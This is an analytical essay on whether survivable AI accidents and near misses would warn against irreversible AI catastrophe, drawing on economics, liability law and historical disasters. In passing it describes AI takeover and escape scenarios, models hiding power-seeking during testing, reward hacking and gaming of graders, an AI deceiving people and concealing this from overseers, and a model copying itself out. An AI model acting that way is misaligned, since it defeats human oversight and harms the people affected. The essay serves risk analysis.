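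Warnings are more likely if the safeguards that fall behind are the ones that contain failures. People should then see accidents become more frequent or more serious as those safeguards fall further behind, as Garfinkel's argument predicts. Control can also grow without people checking more actions. An AI that lacks permission to move money can't steal any, however many transactions it proposes, and automated checks can reserve human attention for the most important decisions. This works as long as developers keep the restrictions in place as their systems become more useful.

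### Early failures unlike the later danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, expect that any clear AI disaster will come from a system much weaker than the superintelligence they fear. A superintelligence, they think, would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to shut it down. They also don't expect harm to grow in proportion to intelligence. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence won't destroy a tenth of the planet, they argue, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human did not travel a tenth of the distance to the moon.

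People might therefore learn the wrong lesson from an early disaster. If a terrorist used AI to cause a pandemic, companies could argue that the real danger was the wrong people having AI, and that they had to hurry to build a system that could defend against pandemics. That might be a reasonable response to terrorism, but it would do nothing about the danger of a misaligned system. If nobody knew how to align the new system, hurrying to build it would bring that danger closer.

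Carlsmith argues that to behave well in testing while planning to seek power after release, an AI needs a model of itself, of the people around it and of the difference between testing and real use. He doesn't count the false information GPT-3 sometimes gave as a warning of this danger. Failures that do warn of it may therefore begin much later than failures in general. If they begin at 6 instead of 0 in the model of jump size, a new system every six months, each 2 units more capable than the last, would give one year of relevant notice instead of two and a half.

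Another disadvantage of small steps, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, is that people get used to them. When a model first tries to escape in a laboratory, people can object that the test was contrived or that the model was playing a role. Later attempts, each slightly more determined or competent than the last, are no longer news.

Their argument is strongest for the public and for politicians, who are likely to react to what a disaster looks like. Engineers can learn from a failure that looks nothing like the later danger, as long as it has the same cause. In a well-known example, developers rewarded an AI for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned that it could score more by circling and hitting targets than by finishing the race. Nobody was in danger, but the failure showed what can happen when developers reward a measurable score instead of what they want. Shah counts it as a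 minor warning shot. Specialists in reinforcement learning already knew about the problem. At least one was annoyed by the attention the boat received, but later admitted that the video of it was the most compelling illustration of the problem.

The boat's failure could not show how an advanced AI might conceal the same fault, so early failures probably tell us more about how bad goals arise than about how a capable system would pursue them. Even so, Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that human corrections might well be enough to avert catastrophe, though he acknowledged that developers might continue despite clear warnings. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% a year later.

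### Christiano's three-year warning

Paul Christiano was among those who had worried about AI without assuming a sudden jump. In November 2026, soon after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation, he gave the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By this he meant that AI systems with their own goals would control what happens on Earth, as humans do now. Even a president would have no more chance of stopping them than a private citizen would have of stopping the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die.

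*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports the board member's estimate for the coming year as about 10%. He also told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that if nothing slows progress, there is a one-in-three chance that AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He may have had different conditions in mind for the two estimates, but if they rest on the same assumptions, he expects a takeover in roughly three out of ten cases where such an AI exists.

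This can sound like a reversal. In 2014 Christiano doubted that one project could gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Kokotajlo later named him as someone who took seriously the possibility that AI might make a failed attempt to take over before a successful one, though Kokotajlo was not certain he had understood Christiano correctly.

However, gradual progress can be fast, so a forecast of three years doesn't imply a jump. The scenario Christiano described to Patel involves an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Each step could be small relative to the research behind it, yet a decade's worth of steps might fit into a year. Christiano also thinks people could be unable to compete with or control a system trained entirely inside a data centre. Its developer might see gradual improvement while everyone else saw no intermediate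 systems. His warning therefore fits his earlier view of how AI progresses, but the scenario leaves much less time for the early failures that made gradual progress seem safer.

His main worry is also about repairs. According to *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026), he worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. He told Patel that fixing these faults and building better graders would help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will find a solution during the explosion.

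Even a visible failure might not be clear to the people who have to respond to it. Christiano warned in Toronto that an AI trying to undermine human control could recruit human allies and exploit conflicts between governments, companies and the public. Gibbs reports that if a government then tried to shut the AI down, an ordinary person might not be able to tell whether AI had caused the crisis, or whether a government or a technology company was abusing it.

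## How a mass-casualty accident differs from an irreversible catastrophe

An AI accident that killed 10,000 people would be one of the worst industrial accidents in history. Society could still investigate it and change course, which nobody could do after an irreversible catastrophe.

| Question | Mass-casualty accident | Irreversible catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone learn from it? | Yes, if enough evidence and institutions survive | Nobody can use the lesson |
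| Can people estimate its frequency from experience? | Roughly, after several accidents | No |
| Can victims get compensation? | Survivors and families can, up to what the company and its insurers can pay | No |
| Can the loss recur? | Yes | No, so all prevention has to come before the first one |
| What happens to later generations? | They inherit the damage but can still make their own choices | They never exist, or can't undo what happened |

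Surviving a catastrophe isn't enough to learn from it. People might live on under AI systems they could no longer shut down. Historians might work out which training error was responsible, but nobody would be able to retrain the systems.

The lesson of an accident is valuable because the accident could happen again. Replacing a faulty part across a fleet of airliners saves lives only because other aircraft would otherwise have crashed. Extinction can happen only once, so there would be no later extinction for its lessons to prevent.

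Experience also provides little evidence about how likely an irreversible catastrophe is. Insurers can estimate how often factories burn down because many have. There is no record of human extinctions, and there would be none whether the risk was high or low. Fifty years without a catastrophe would happen 95% of the time if the yearly chance were 0.1%, and 61% of the time if it were 1%, so such a period would be only weak evidence for the lower figure.

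An accident that society survives is still primarily a moral disaster, whatever engineers later learn from it, because people die and their families' loss is permanent. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, describes a regulator who doesn't demand strong safety measures because they believe only an accident could win political support for banning dangerous AI. This regulator intends the harm to have a good effect, and so treats the people who die as a mere means of helping others.

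### An illustrative calculation

Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of an AI accident that kills 10,000 people. (These numbers are invented.) If nobody learned anything from the accidents, on average they would happen ten years apart and the third would happen after 30 years.

Now suppose people learn enough from each accident to halve the yearly chance of another, from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%. The average waits become 10, 20 and 40 years, so the third accident comes after 70 years on average. Over the first 50 years, learning reduces the expected number of accidents from five to about 2.3, and expected deaths from 50,000 to about 23,000. It can't prevent the 10,000 deaths in the first accident, because the learning begins only after that accident.

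Compare this with an irreversible event that has a 1% chance of happening each year. The chance that it happens within 50 years is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39.5%

People never get to learn from the event, so its yearly chance stays at 1% unless they find another way to lower it. If they halve it at the start, the chance of the event happening within 50 years falls to about 22%. If they halve it only after 25 years, the 50-year chance is about 31%.

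The irreversible event is a tenth as likely as the first accident, but its expected harm is far greater. The accident's expected death toll in the first year is 1,000. If the irreversible event is extinction, its expected toll is about 80 million (1% of the world's population), even without counting future generations. This comparison depends on the 1% probability assigned to the irreversible event, which no one can confirm from accident records.

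The example also treats the two risks as separate. If they share a cause, repairs after each accident might also lower the 1% risk. Although a survivable accident is a terrible way to learn, it can then help prevent an irreversible one.

### What waiting is worth

Economists have a method for calculating how cautious to be about an irreversible decision. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a guide to cost-benefit analysis, traces the method to two 1974 works, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and one by Claude Henry. The chapter uses the example of a forest that its owner could clear for farming. The numbers below are invented.

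Suppose farming is worth 60 in each of two periods, so clearing the forest now is worth 120. Leaving it standing is worth 20 in the first period. In the second, it is equally likely to be worth 160, if somebody discovers a valuable medicine there, or 20, if nobody does, for an average of 90. Preserving the forest for both periods is therefore worth 110, so clearing it would be better if the owner had to choose once and for all.

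But the owner can wait one period, find out about the medicine, and clear the forest only if there is none. Waiting is worth

20 + (½ × 160) + (½ × 60) = 130

This is 10 more than the better of the two immediate commitments. That gain is the quasi-option value.

This holds even if the owner doesn't dislike risk, since the calculation uses plain averages. But it requires the owner to learn something by the second period. Otherwise, waiting would be worth at most 110, and clearing the forest now would be the right choice.

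Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) concluded that efficient policy in such cases will generally involve some restriction of the activity. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the argument for caution holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to give up consumption in one period for more in another. The extra value can also be small. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which this value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how much the forests were worth to the rest of the world.

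Publishing an AI model's weights is a similar decision, because the developer can't take back copies that other people have downloaded. Delaying publication by six months achieves little unless testers use the time well. If they discover during the delay that the model can help build a biological weapon, the developer can still keep the weights private.

When the worst possible outcome is a survivable accident, a developer can also learn by releasing the model, for example as an online service, watching what happens and withdrawing it if somebody gets hurt. This is a cruel way to learn if thousands of people die, but it produces information. For an irreversible catastrophe, the information has to come from other sources, such as laboratory tests, theory or smaller failures with the same cause.

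Waiting can also cause permanent losses. The OECD gives the example of global warming, where money spent on controlling emissions can't be recovered, but the planet keeps warming while governments wait for better science. Similarly, a patient might die during a pause in AI development because nobody had found a treatment that a better model would have found. A full calculation has to include that irreversible loss. But a pause, unlike an extinction, leaves people alive who can end it if they decide it is doing too much harm.

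### Adopting a technology while learning about its harms

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) apply similar reasoning to a technology that could spread through the whole economy. Each sector in their model starts with an old, safe technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some of the sectors that switched can go back, but others can't and suffer continuing damage. The damage from misuse is proportional to the technology's capability.

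Nobody knows at first whether there will be a disaster. Each year without one makes it less likely that one is coming. A planner who wants the best average outcome should switch a sector to the new technology when

this year's gain > μ × λ × η × L

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector couldn't switch back. L is the total value, now and in the future, that the sector would lose if it couldn't switch back.

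In the paper's example, μ starts at 20%, η is one half, and λ is 0.05 because a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. Their product is 0.5%, so a sector should wait until one year's gain exceeds 0.5% of the possible loss. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8% and the required gain to about 0.2% of the possible loss.

The planner therefore starts with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and adds the others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%.

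There are two reasons to adopt a better technology more slowly. The possible damage grows along with the technology, and when output grows quickly, more of its total value lies far in the future, so a few years' delay loses relatively little of it. Adoption of the faster-growing technology still starts earlier, although it finishes later. By the paper's formula, the first sector switches after about 9 years, compared with about 18 years for the slower-growing technology.

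This result holds only if damages are large. For sectors where a disaster would cost less than the technology produces, Acemoglu and Lensman find instead that faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

The disaster in the model is much closer to a mass-casualty accident than to extinction, because the economy continues afterwards and half of the sectors that had switched can go back. The model also treats damage as a loss that more output could offset, and Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that this may not be right for existential risk.

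The model's assumption that each year without a disaster is evidence of safety is also doubtful for an irreversible AI catastrophe. That assumption holds in the model because a dangerous technology is equally likely to cause its disaster in any year. If AI can cause an irreversible catastrophe only after it passes some level of capability, the years before then reveal almost nothing about the danger, and a planner who followed the model would grow more confident as the danger approached.

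The model may also be too pessimistic because in it people learn about the danger only as time passes, no matter how many sectors use the technology. Aviation engineers, by contrast, learned a great deal by flying. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that early use in a few sectors might help people learn but might also increase the risk, and they leave the question to later research.

### Liability and market pressure

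Private companies in the same model switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. In the paper's illustration, a company counts the square root of the social damage, so if a disaster would cost society four times a sector's output, the company acts as if it would cost twice the output. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing use of the technology, or keeping it out of the sectors with the greatest potential for harm until the risk is low enough.

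Customers and courts can also make a company bear more of the damage its product causes. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains that a company will spend money on safety beforehand if it expects that hurting people would lead to lost sales, lawsuits and a damaged reputation. The three researchers, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, add that many people in AI companies also care about safety for its own sake.

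These incentives have gaps even for ordinary products. Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles in 2018 over a possible brake fault, which can kill a pedestrian who never chose to buy the car. AI has the same problem on a larger scale, and its customers usually can't judge how safe a complex model is.

Shareholders also have too little financial reason to prevent harm that exceeds what their company can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion builds a system that has a 1% chance of doing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is only $1 billion. A safety measure that cost $2 billion and removed the risk would save society 25 times its price, but the shareholders would lose money on it.

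Liability is a weak deterrent against the worst mass-casualty accidents. If courts awarded $10 million for each of 10,000 deaths, the damages would come to $100 billion. That would use up everything a company worth $100 billion had, so killing ten times as many people would cost its shareholders nothing extra. Liability fails completely for an irreversible catastrophe, because nobody could bring or enforce a claim. Askell and colleagues add that future generations can't penalise the companies that harm them.

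Askell and colleagues also connect the failure of liability to capability jumps. A company that leaps years ahead of its rivals might be able to seize resources or undermine its competitors, and would then have little reason to care what customers thought. Courts might also be too slow to stop it. They think this could happen without a jump if progress were fast enough. They conclude that rules and oversight that apply before an accident may then be more effective than penalties afterwards.

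In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) agrees that nobody can collect damages after an irreversible catastrophe, and proposes collecting them earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, a court would make the company pay for the larger risk as well as the harm it caused.

In Weil's example, an AI system recruiting for a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from the people in charge. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives an extra $20 million. A company that expected to pay this much would have good reason to find the fault before it caused harm.

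The court would need to estimate the 0.2%, and it couldn't do so from experience. The extra damages should have been $200 million if the true figure were 0.02%, or $20 billion if it were 2%. Weil replies that any policy to reduce AI risk involves a similar guess, and that a jury can at least guess after seeing how the system failed. American law is another obstacle because it usually requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, which go beyond the victims' own losses.

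The proposal also depends on survivable accidents coming first, and Weil says it works badly if companies don't expect any. Replying to a reader's question on a forum summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also conceded that the threat of enormous damages could lead companies to prevent the small accidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. Weil suggests awarding the extra damages only to the extent that the best way of preventing the small accident would also have made a catastrophe less likely. Weil also wants companies to carry insurance that increases with their systems' dangerous capabilities, so that they would pay something for the risk before any accident.

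Markets might restrain AI systems as well as the companies. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent divides the capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises its score, such as passing tests without solving the problem. When agents divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI and want fewer workers, so wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining useful AI work more profitable. The agents' objective includes their firm's profit as well as their score, so this draws them back towards useful work.

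However, diversion also raises the chance of a loss that hits the whole economy, which weakens the restraint. If q is the probability of that loss and ρ is the share of output that survives it, firms can expect to keep a fraction of their profit equal to

m = 1 − q + ρq

With a 20% chance of losing half of all output, m is 0.9, so useful work is worth 10% less to an agent, while its test score is worth as much as before. If the same 20% chance is of losing all output, m falls to 0.8. Market pressure therefore weakens as the common loss grows.

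For some parameter values, the model has two stable outcomes, one with little diversion and one with a lot. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates gave a single outcome with relatively little diversion. Pinter calls this exercise exploratory, and the AI models' opinions are not measurements of how agents behave.

### When a survivable accident leaves nobody able to respond

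The number of deaths doesn't determine whether an accident is an irreversible catastrophe. Suppose an AI system disables power grids and payment systems in dozens of countries, and two million people die in the disorder. Most governments can no longer pay their officials or enforce their laws. A few data centres with their own power plants and guards keep training larger models.

If humanity survives an accident but can't investigate it or change course, it is not a mass-casualty accident as defined here. It isn't necessarily an irreversible catastrophe either, because governments might recover within ten years. But if a system able to take permanent control arrives after five years, the accident was the point of no return, although nobody could have known that at the time.

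If the same accident had also destroyed the data centres and the factories that make AI chips, it might have killed more people but given the survivors decades to respond. Whether survivors have time to respond depends on how quickly governments and other institutions recover compared with how quickly AI development continues.

### A catastrophe built from survivable harms

Many small harms could also add up to an irreversible catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive view and argues that it overlooks accumulative risk, in which a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until a trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

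Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, mass surveillance has destroyed trust in government, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, riots spread, and mutual distrust hinders the repairs. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. A society not already weakened in these ways might have recovered from the same blackout.

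An invented example shows how this could happen without any single large disaster. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of resilience, loses 10 in each crisis, and regains 6 before the next one. It survives the first 23 crises but has only 8 units left before the 24th, so it collapses, even though this crisis is no larger than the first. Investigating each crisis and repairing its cause wouldn't have prevented the collapse if the next crisis always had a different cause and nobody noticed that the recoveries were incomplete.

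One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points out that COVID-19 quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread around the world, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most of the disrupted economies recovered. The scenario shows that an accumulative catastrophe is conceivable, but not how likely one is.

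For decisive risks, Kasirzadeh recommends central control, with international monitoring of advanced AI and plans for a rapid emergency response, much as governments try to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Accumulative risks would instead be handled by many bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find, as financial regulators do. Kasirzadeh concedes that nobody yet has good methods for recognising when the accumulated damage is becoming critical.

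Accidents also give less warning of accumulative risk, which Vredenburgh illustrates with banks. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so isolated failures caused little harm and didn't lead to stricter rules. The banking system grew fragile while each bank's troubles looked manageable. Central banks now run stress tests, which estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock, and Vredenburgh suggests developing similar tests of how vulnerable society is to AI.

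Vredenburgh was responding to work by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne on how humanity might survive AI. They point out that the speed of a catastrophe is separate from the kind of harm it does. A sudden nuclear war could leave people alive but permanently close to starvation, while AI systems could gather power over many years before causing extinction.

### Precaution when no single step is decisive

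If governments can't rely on accidents for a warning, they might act before one happens. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, a decision-maker should not choose a policy that carries a high enough chance of very serious harm. Vredenburgh argues that the principle is hard to apply to AI because whether it rules out a policy depends on how many decisions people consider together.

As an invented example, suppose each new AI system adds a 0.1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe, and a government will accept a total chance of at most 5%. Each system falls far below the limit and might improve medicine or public services, so a government that judged them one at a time would approve them all. After 100 systems, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 9.5%, which the government would have rejected if it had considered them together. The principle doesn't specify whether to judge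 systems separately or together, and Vredenburgh expects politicians to take the narrower view, as they often have with climate change.

Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a point about politics. They add that a ban in one region might achieve little, because the United States and China could carry on. But they think an ideal decision-maker could still apply the principle, and would count the effect of each step on later ones. A year of AI development makes further development more likely, because companies and public services come to depend on the technology. The risk from that later development belongs in the assessment of this year's decision, even if this year's systems are nearly harmless.

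They also argue that a risk that grows every year must eventually pass any fixed limit, and the principle would then require a ban, even if nobody could tell exactly when the limit was passed. In the invented example, the 52nd system brings the total above 5%. Its developer could fairly object that it was no more dangerous than any of the 51 before it. Vredenburgh expects this difficulty, because the real limit is probably vague and no single system ever seems to be the one that crosses it.

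A government could avoid some of the argument by setting a limit on total AI risk in advance, as countries do when they limit the total fish catch for a year. A boat that arrives after the limit is reached has to stop, even though it has done nothing worse than the others. Fisheries officials can weigh the catch, but a government would have to judge whether each AI system added 0.1% or 0.01% to the risk. At the lower figure, it could approve more than 500 systems before the total reached 5%.

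## Whether great harm leads to correction

A government that has set no limit on AI risk in advance may still act after an accident. Past disasters of other kinds give little evidence that its response will be stronger if the accident kills more people. Some disasters that killed few people led to permanent changes in the rules, while one that killed millions led to surprisingly little change.

### Six disasters compared

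| Disaster | Deaths | Understanding of the cause | Lasting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None measurable | Clear within months | Better training and control rooms, and a system for sharing reports of incidents |
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | About 100 | Clear within weeks | Companies must show that a new drug is safe before they sell it |
| USS Thresher, 1963 | 129 | Only probable | A strict safety programme for submarines |
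| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 | Clear after the second crash | Redesigned aircraft and stricter certification |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 within months, perhaps thousands later | Wrong at first | Modified reactors and a treaty on reporting accidents |
| COVID-19 | 15 to 35 million | Origin still in dispute | An international agreement, but few new limits on risky laboratory work |

In 1937 an American company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. The company had checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but not its safety, because the law didn't require safety tests. About 100 people died, many of them children, and within a year Congress had changed the law. Doctors could trace the deaths to a single product, and reformers already had a bill that had been stuck in Congress since 1933.

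After a disaster, a government may carry out a plan it already had, even if the plan doesn't address the cause. *If Anyone Builds It* gives the example of the September 11 attacks, after which the United States overthrew the government of Iraq. That government had little to do with the attacks, but some American officials had wanted to remove it for years.

COVID-19 killed at least 150,000 times as many people as the elixir. Biosecurity experts had long worried about laboratory leaks, especially from gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses deadlier or more contagious. Researchers still argue about whether a leak started the pandemic. If Anyone Builds It argues that even a remote chance that one did should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, yet in August 2025 such research continued largely unrestricted. The American government seemed inclined to stop funding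 it, but countries had done little to coordinate, and the subject had become so political that new rules may now be harder to pass.

The dispute over the virus's origin can't be the whole explanation. Mask stockpiles, sewage monitoring and ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air would help against a virus from any source, and governments have bought little of this protection. They did adopt a pandemic agreement through the World Health Organization in 2025. A high death toll may even hinder an inquiry, because anyone responsible has more to lose by admitting their role.

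The accident at Three Mile Island harmed almost nobody, yet it led to a correction that closely matched its cause. A valve stuck open, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the water cooling the reactor. A presidential commission found that almost the same thing had happened eighteen months earlier at a plant in Ohio, where the reactor was running at low power and escaped damage. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had warned colleagues, but nobody told the operators at Three Mile Island. After the accident, the industry set up an institute to pass on such reports.

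The first official explanation of the Chernobyl accident put too little weight on the reactor's design. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart et al., 2026) describes how haste contributed to the accident. The Soviet leadership wanted nuclear plants built quickly, and the industry ignored design flaws. On the night of the accident, a safety test started many hours late because nearby factories needed the electricity to meet their quarterly quotas. Soviet officials nevertheless blamed mainly the operators, and in 1986 international advisers largely accepted that account. In 1992 the advisers revised it to put much more weight on the design, including control rods that could briefly increase the reactor's power as they went in. By then Soviet engineers had already modified the other reactors of that type. Engineers can therefore repair the right fault while the official explanation is still wrong,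 but people who read only the explanation will learn the wrong lesson.

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX come closest to a controlled comparison. The first killed 189 people in October 2018. The aircraft had a new automatic system that could push its nose down. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing had told regulators the system's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of safety, although the 737 MAX version differed in important ways that the company didn't explain to pilots. After the crash, the American regulator reminded pilots how to respond to a fault and let the aircraft keep flying. The second crash, the following March, killed fewer people, 157, but regulators then grounded every 737 MAX for well over a year. Satellite data suggested that both aircraft had followed similar paths before they fell, so regulators could no longer treat the first crash as a freak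 event.

An organisation can make corrections after a disaster even if it knows only the probable cause. The USS Thresher sank in water too deep for investigators to recover it, so the Navy never knew exactly what had failed. The Navy still created SUBSAFE, a programme to check the work that keeps water out of a submarine's hull. According to Kroll and colleagues, the Navy has since lost only one vessel under the programme in an accident, the USS Scorpion. The Navy had cut safety-critical work from the Scorpion's overhaul to return it to service sooner.

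These six well-known disasters show that millions of deaths may not be enough to bring about a correction, and that a correction can happen without any deaths. But six well-known cases can't show how much the number of deaths matters on average. In five of them, somebody identified a product or design to change and had the authority to change it. COVID-19 was the exception, because preventing another pandemic means changing thousands of laboratories, markets and farms in many countries.

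### What people learn from a lucky escape

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people often learn the opposite of what they should from near misses. If deaths aren't necessary for correction, near misses ought to be the best kind of warning, because they give information and hurt nobody. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked students and NASA staff and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission either succeeded, failed, or escaped failure only by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from that of the manager whose mission failed.

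In further studies, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. Dillon and Tinsley found that the people who knew felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. Their choice could have been reasonable if they had learned from the near miss that the danger was smaller than they thought.

An invented example shows how much a lucky escape should reassure people. Suppose a seal on a rocket sometimes leaks. Engineers think each leak has either a 5% or a 30% chance of destroying the rocket, and consider both figures equally likely, so the average risk is 17.5% per leak. Then three leaks do no harm. By Bayes' rule, the lower figure now has a 71% chance of being right. The engineers have some reason to feel safer, but the average risk is still about 12% per leak. If they had previously believed that the seal never leaked,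 the three harmless leaks should make them much more worried.

Near misses can make people feel safer, and expertise doesn't seem to prevent this. Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports a 2011 study of ordinary people and specialists in risk and natural disasters. In both groups, participants who had experienced a near miss with a flood chose less insurance than the others, and some chose none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

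How people respond to a near miss depends partly on how they interpret it. In a 2012 abstract quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin report that people underestimate later danger when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Dillon says in *Close encounters* that people who see it as a disaster that almost happened are more likely to take precautions. The same facts can support either interpretation. For example, if an AI developer catches a model copying itself to an outside server, the developer can announce that its monitoring worked, or that the model would have escaped if the engineer on duty had been away.

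Many of the experiments used imaginary hurricanes, and results from outside the laboratory are more mixed. In 1996 people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. Dillon notes that this false alarm had only a minor influence on who left when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, reviews research in which some farmers became more careful after a near miss and others took more risks. The extra care could fade with time.

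Organisations can also improve. NASA recorded near misses better, and used them more, when its leaders stressed both safety and the importance of the project, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. Tinsley still concludes that many man-made disasters, perhaps most, follow near misses from which an organisation could have learned. That doesn't mean most near misses lead to disasters, because investigators look for earlier signs after an accident and seldom examine sites where the same signs weren't followed by one.

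### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied what happens when an organisation has many near misses in a row. In her account of the 1986 Challenger disaster, she called the process normalisation of deviance. Engineers see damage that the design didn't allow for. The flight ends safely, so they decide that this much damage is acceptable, and it becomes the standard for judging the next flight. When slightly worse damage appears, it is only a small departure from the new standard.

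On several space shuttle flights, hot gas damaged the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, but the crew returned safely each time. Some engineers warned repeatedly against launching in the cold, because the rubber would seal less well. Kroll and colleagues write that pressure at NASA and its contractor kept those warnings from stopping a later cold-weather launch. The shuttle broke apart soon after liftoff, and all seven people on board died.

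After seven deaths and a famous inquiry, NASA redesigned the joints that had failed on Challenger, but it did not permanently stop treating recurring faults as acceptable. Pieces of insulating foam kept breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank on later flights, and managers came to treat this as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a piece of foam made a hole in Columbia's wing, and seven more astronauts died. The investigation board drew explicit parallels with Challenger.

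With AI, the early deviations may also be funny. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users, even saying it would report them to the police, which it had no means of doing. People turned its threats into jokes and songs while Microsoft adjusted the program. Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that a weak AI's attempts at manipulation will usually look like this. People laugh when a small child threatens to kill them because nearly all children grow up into decent adults, but nobody has that assurance about AI.

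Gwern adds that similar personas have appeared in later models, and concludes that the adjustments fixed nothing fundamental. This recurrence is weaker evidence than it seems, because the later models were probably trained on internet text about Sydney and may have been imitating a well-known character. Still, it shows that a developer can repair one model and find the same behaviour in the next.

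### Which AI disasters might work as warnings

One paper lists eight conditions for a warning that could stop frontier AI development and assesses several kinds of event against them. It predicts that every kind will fail to meet at least one condition.

| Event | In its favour | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic caused with AI's help | Visceral, sudden and unexpected | Hard to trace to AI; people would want more AI for medicine; might come too late |
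| A cyberattack on infrastructure | Likely, visceral and fairly easy to trace to AI | Few would be surprised; people might want more AI for defence |
| AI in military command | Already in use | Secret and gradual; makes armed forces want more of it |
| Armed robots against soldiers or crowds | Visceral | Gradual; people may blame the robot's maker or the police |
| AI-written software for drones | Could greatly surprise military experts | May look like ordinary progress; rivals would want it too |

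To trace a pandemic to AI, investigators would have to find out that somebody made the virus, and then that the person couldn't have done it without AI. An AI company might have the conversations, but it might have deleted them or failed to notice that they were dangerous, or it might prefer to keep quiet. A careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts or use a model that nobody monitors. A severe pandemic could also keep governments too busy to regulate AI while barely slowing its development.

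Two earlier cyberattacks suggest that disrupting daily life attracts more attention than technical damage does. In 2015 hackers cut off the electricity of about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, which drew little attention outside the security profession. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down, and motorists queued to panic-buy petrol.

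These judgements are sensible if only a halt counts as success, but they are too pessimistic about narrower corrections. Within three months of the Colonial Pipeline attack, the American government had replaced voluntary cybersecurity guidelines for important pipelines with binding rules. The attack did not turn people against computers, so it would have failed the condition that a warning must create a backlash against the technology, but it still led to rules that made another attack harder.

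The conclusion about pandemics may put too much weight on the difficulty of tracing one to AI. If the police caught the attacker, they might find the conversations with the AI on a laptop, which would make the link obvious. But policy can stay the same even when many people believe they know the cause. Many are convinced that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and there is still no general worldwide ban on the experiments they blame.

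The writers also judge each event by itself and say little about the combined effect of several. They acknowledge at the end that a series of shocks and imperfect laws might work where one event would not, if there is time. This fits the finding by DeLeo and colleagues that policy usually follows accumulated experience.

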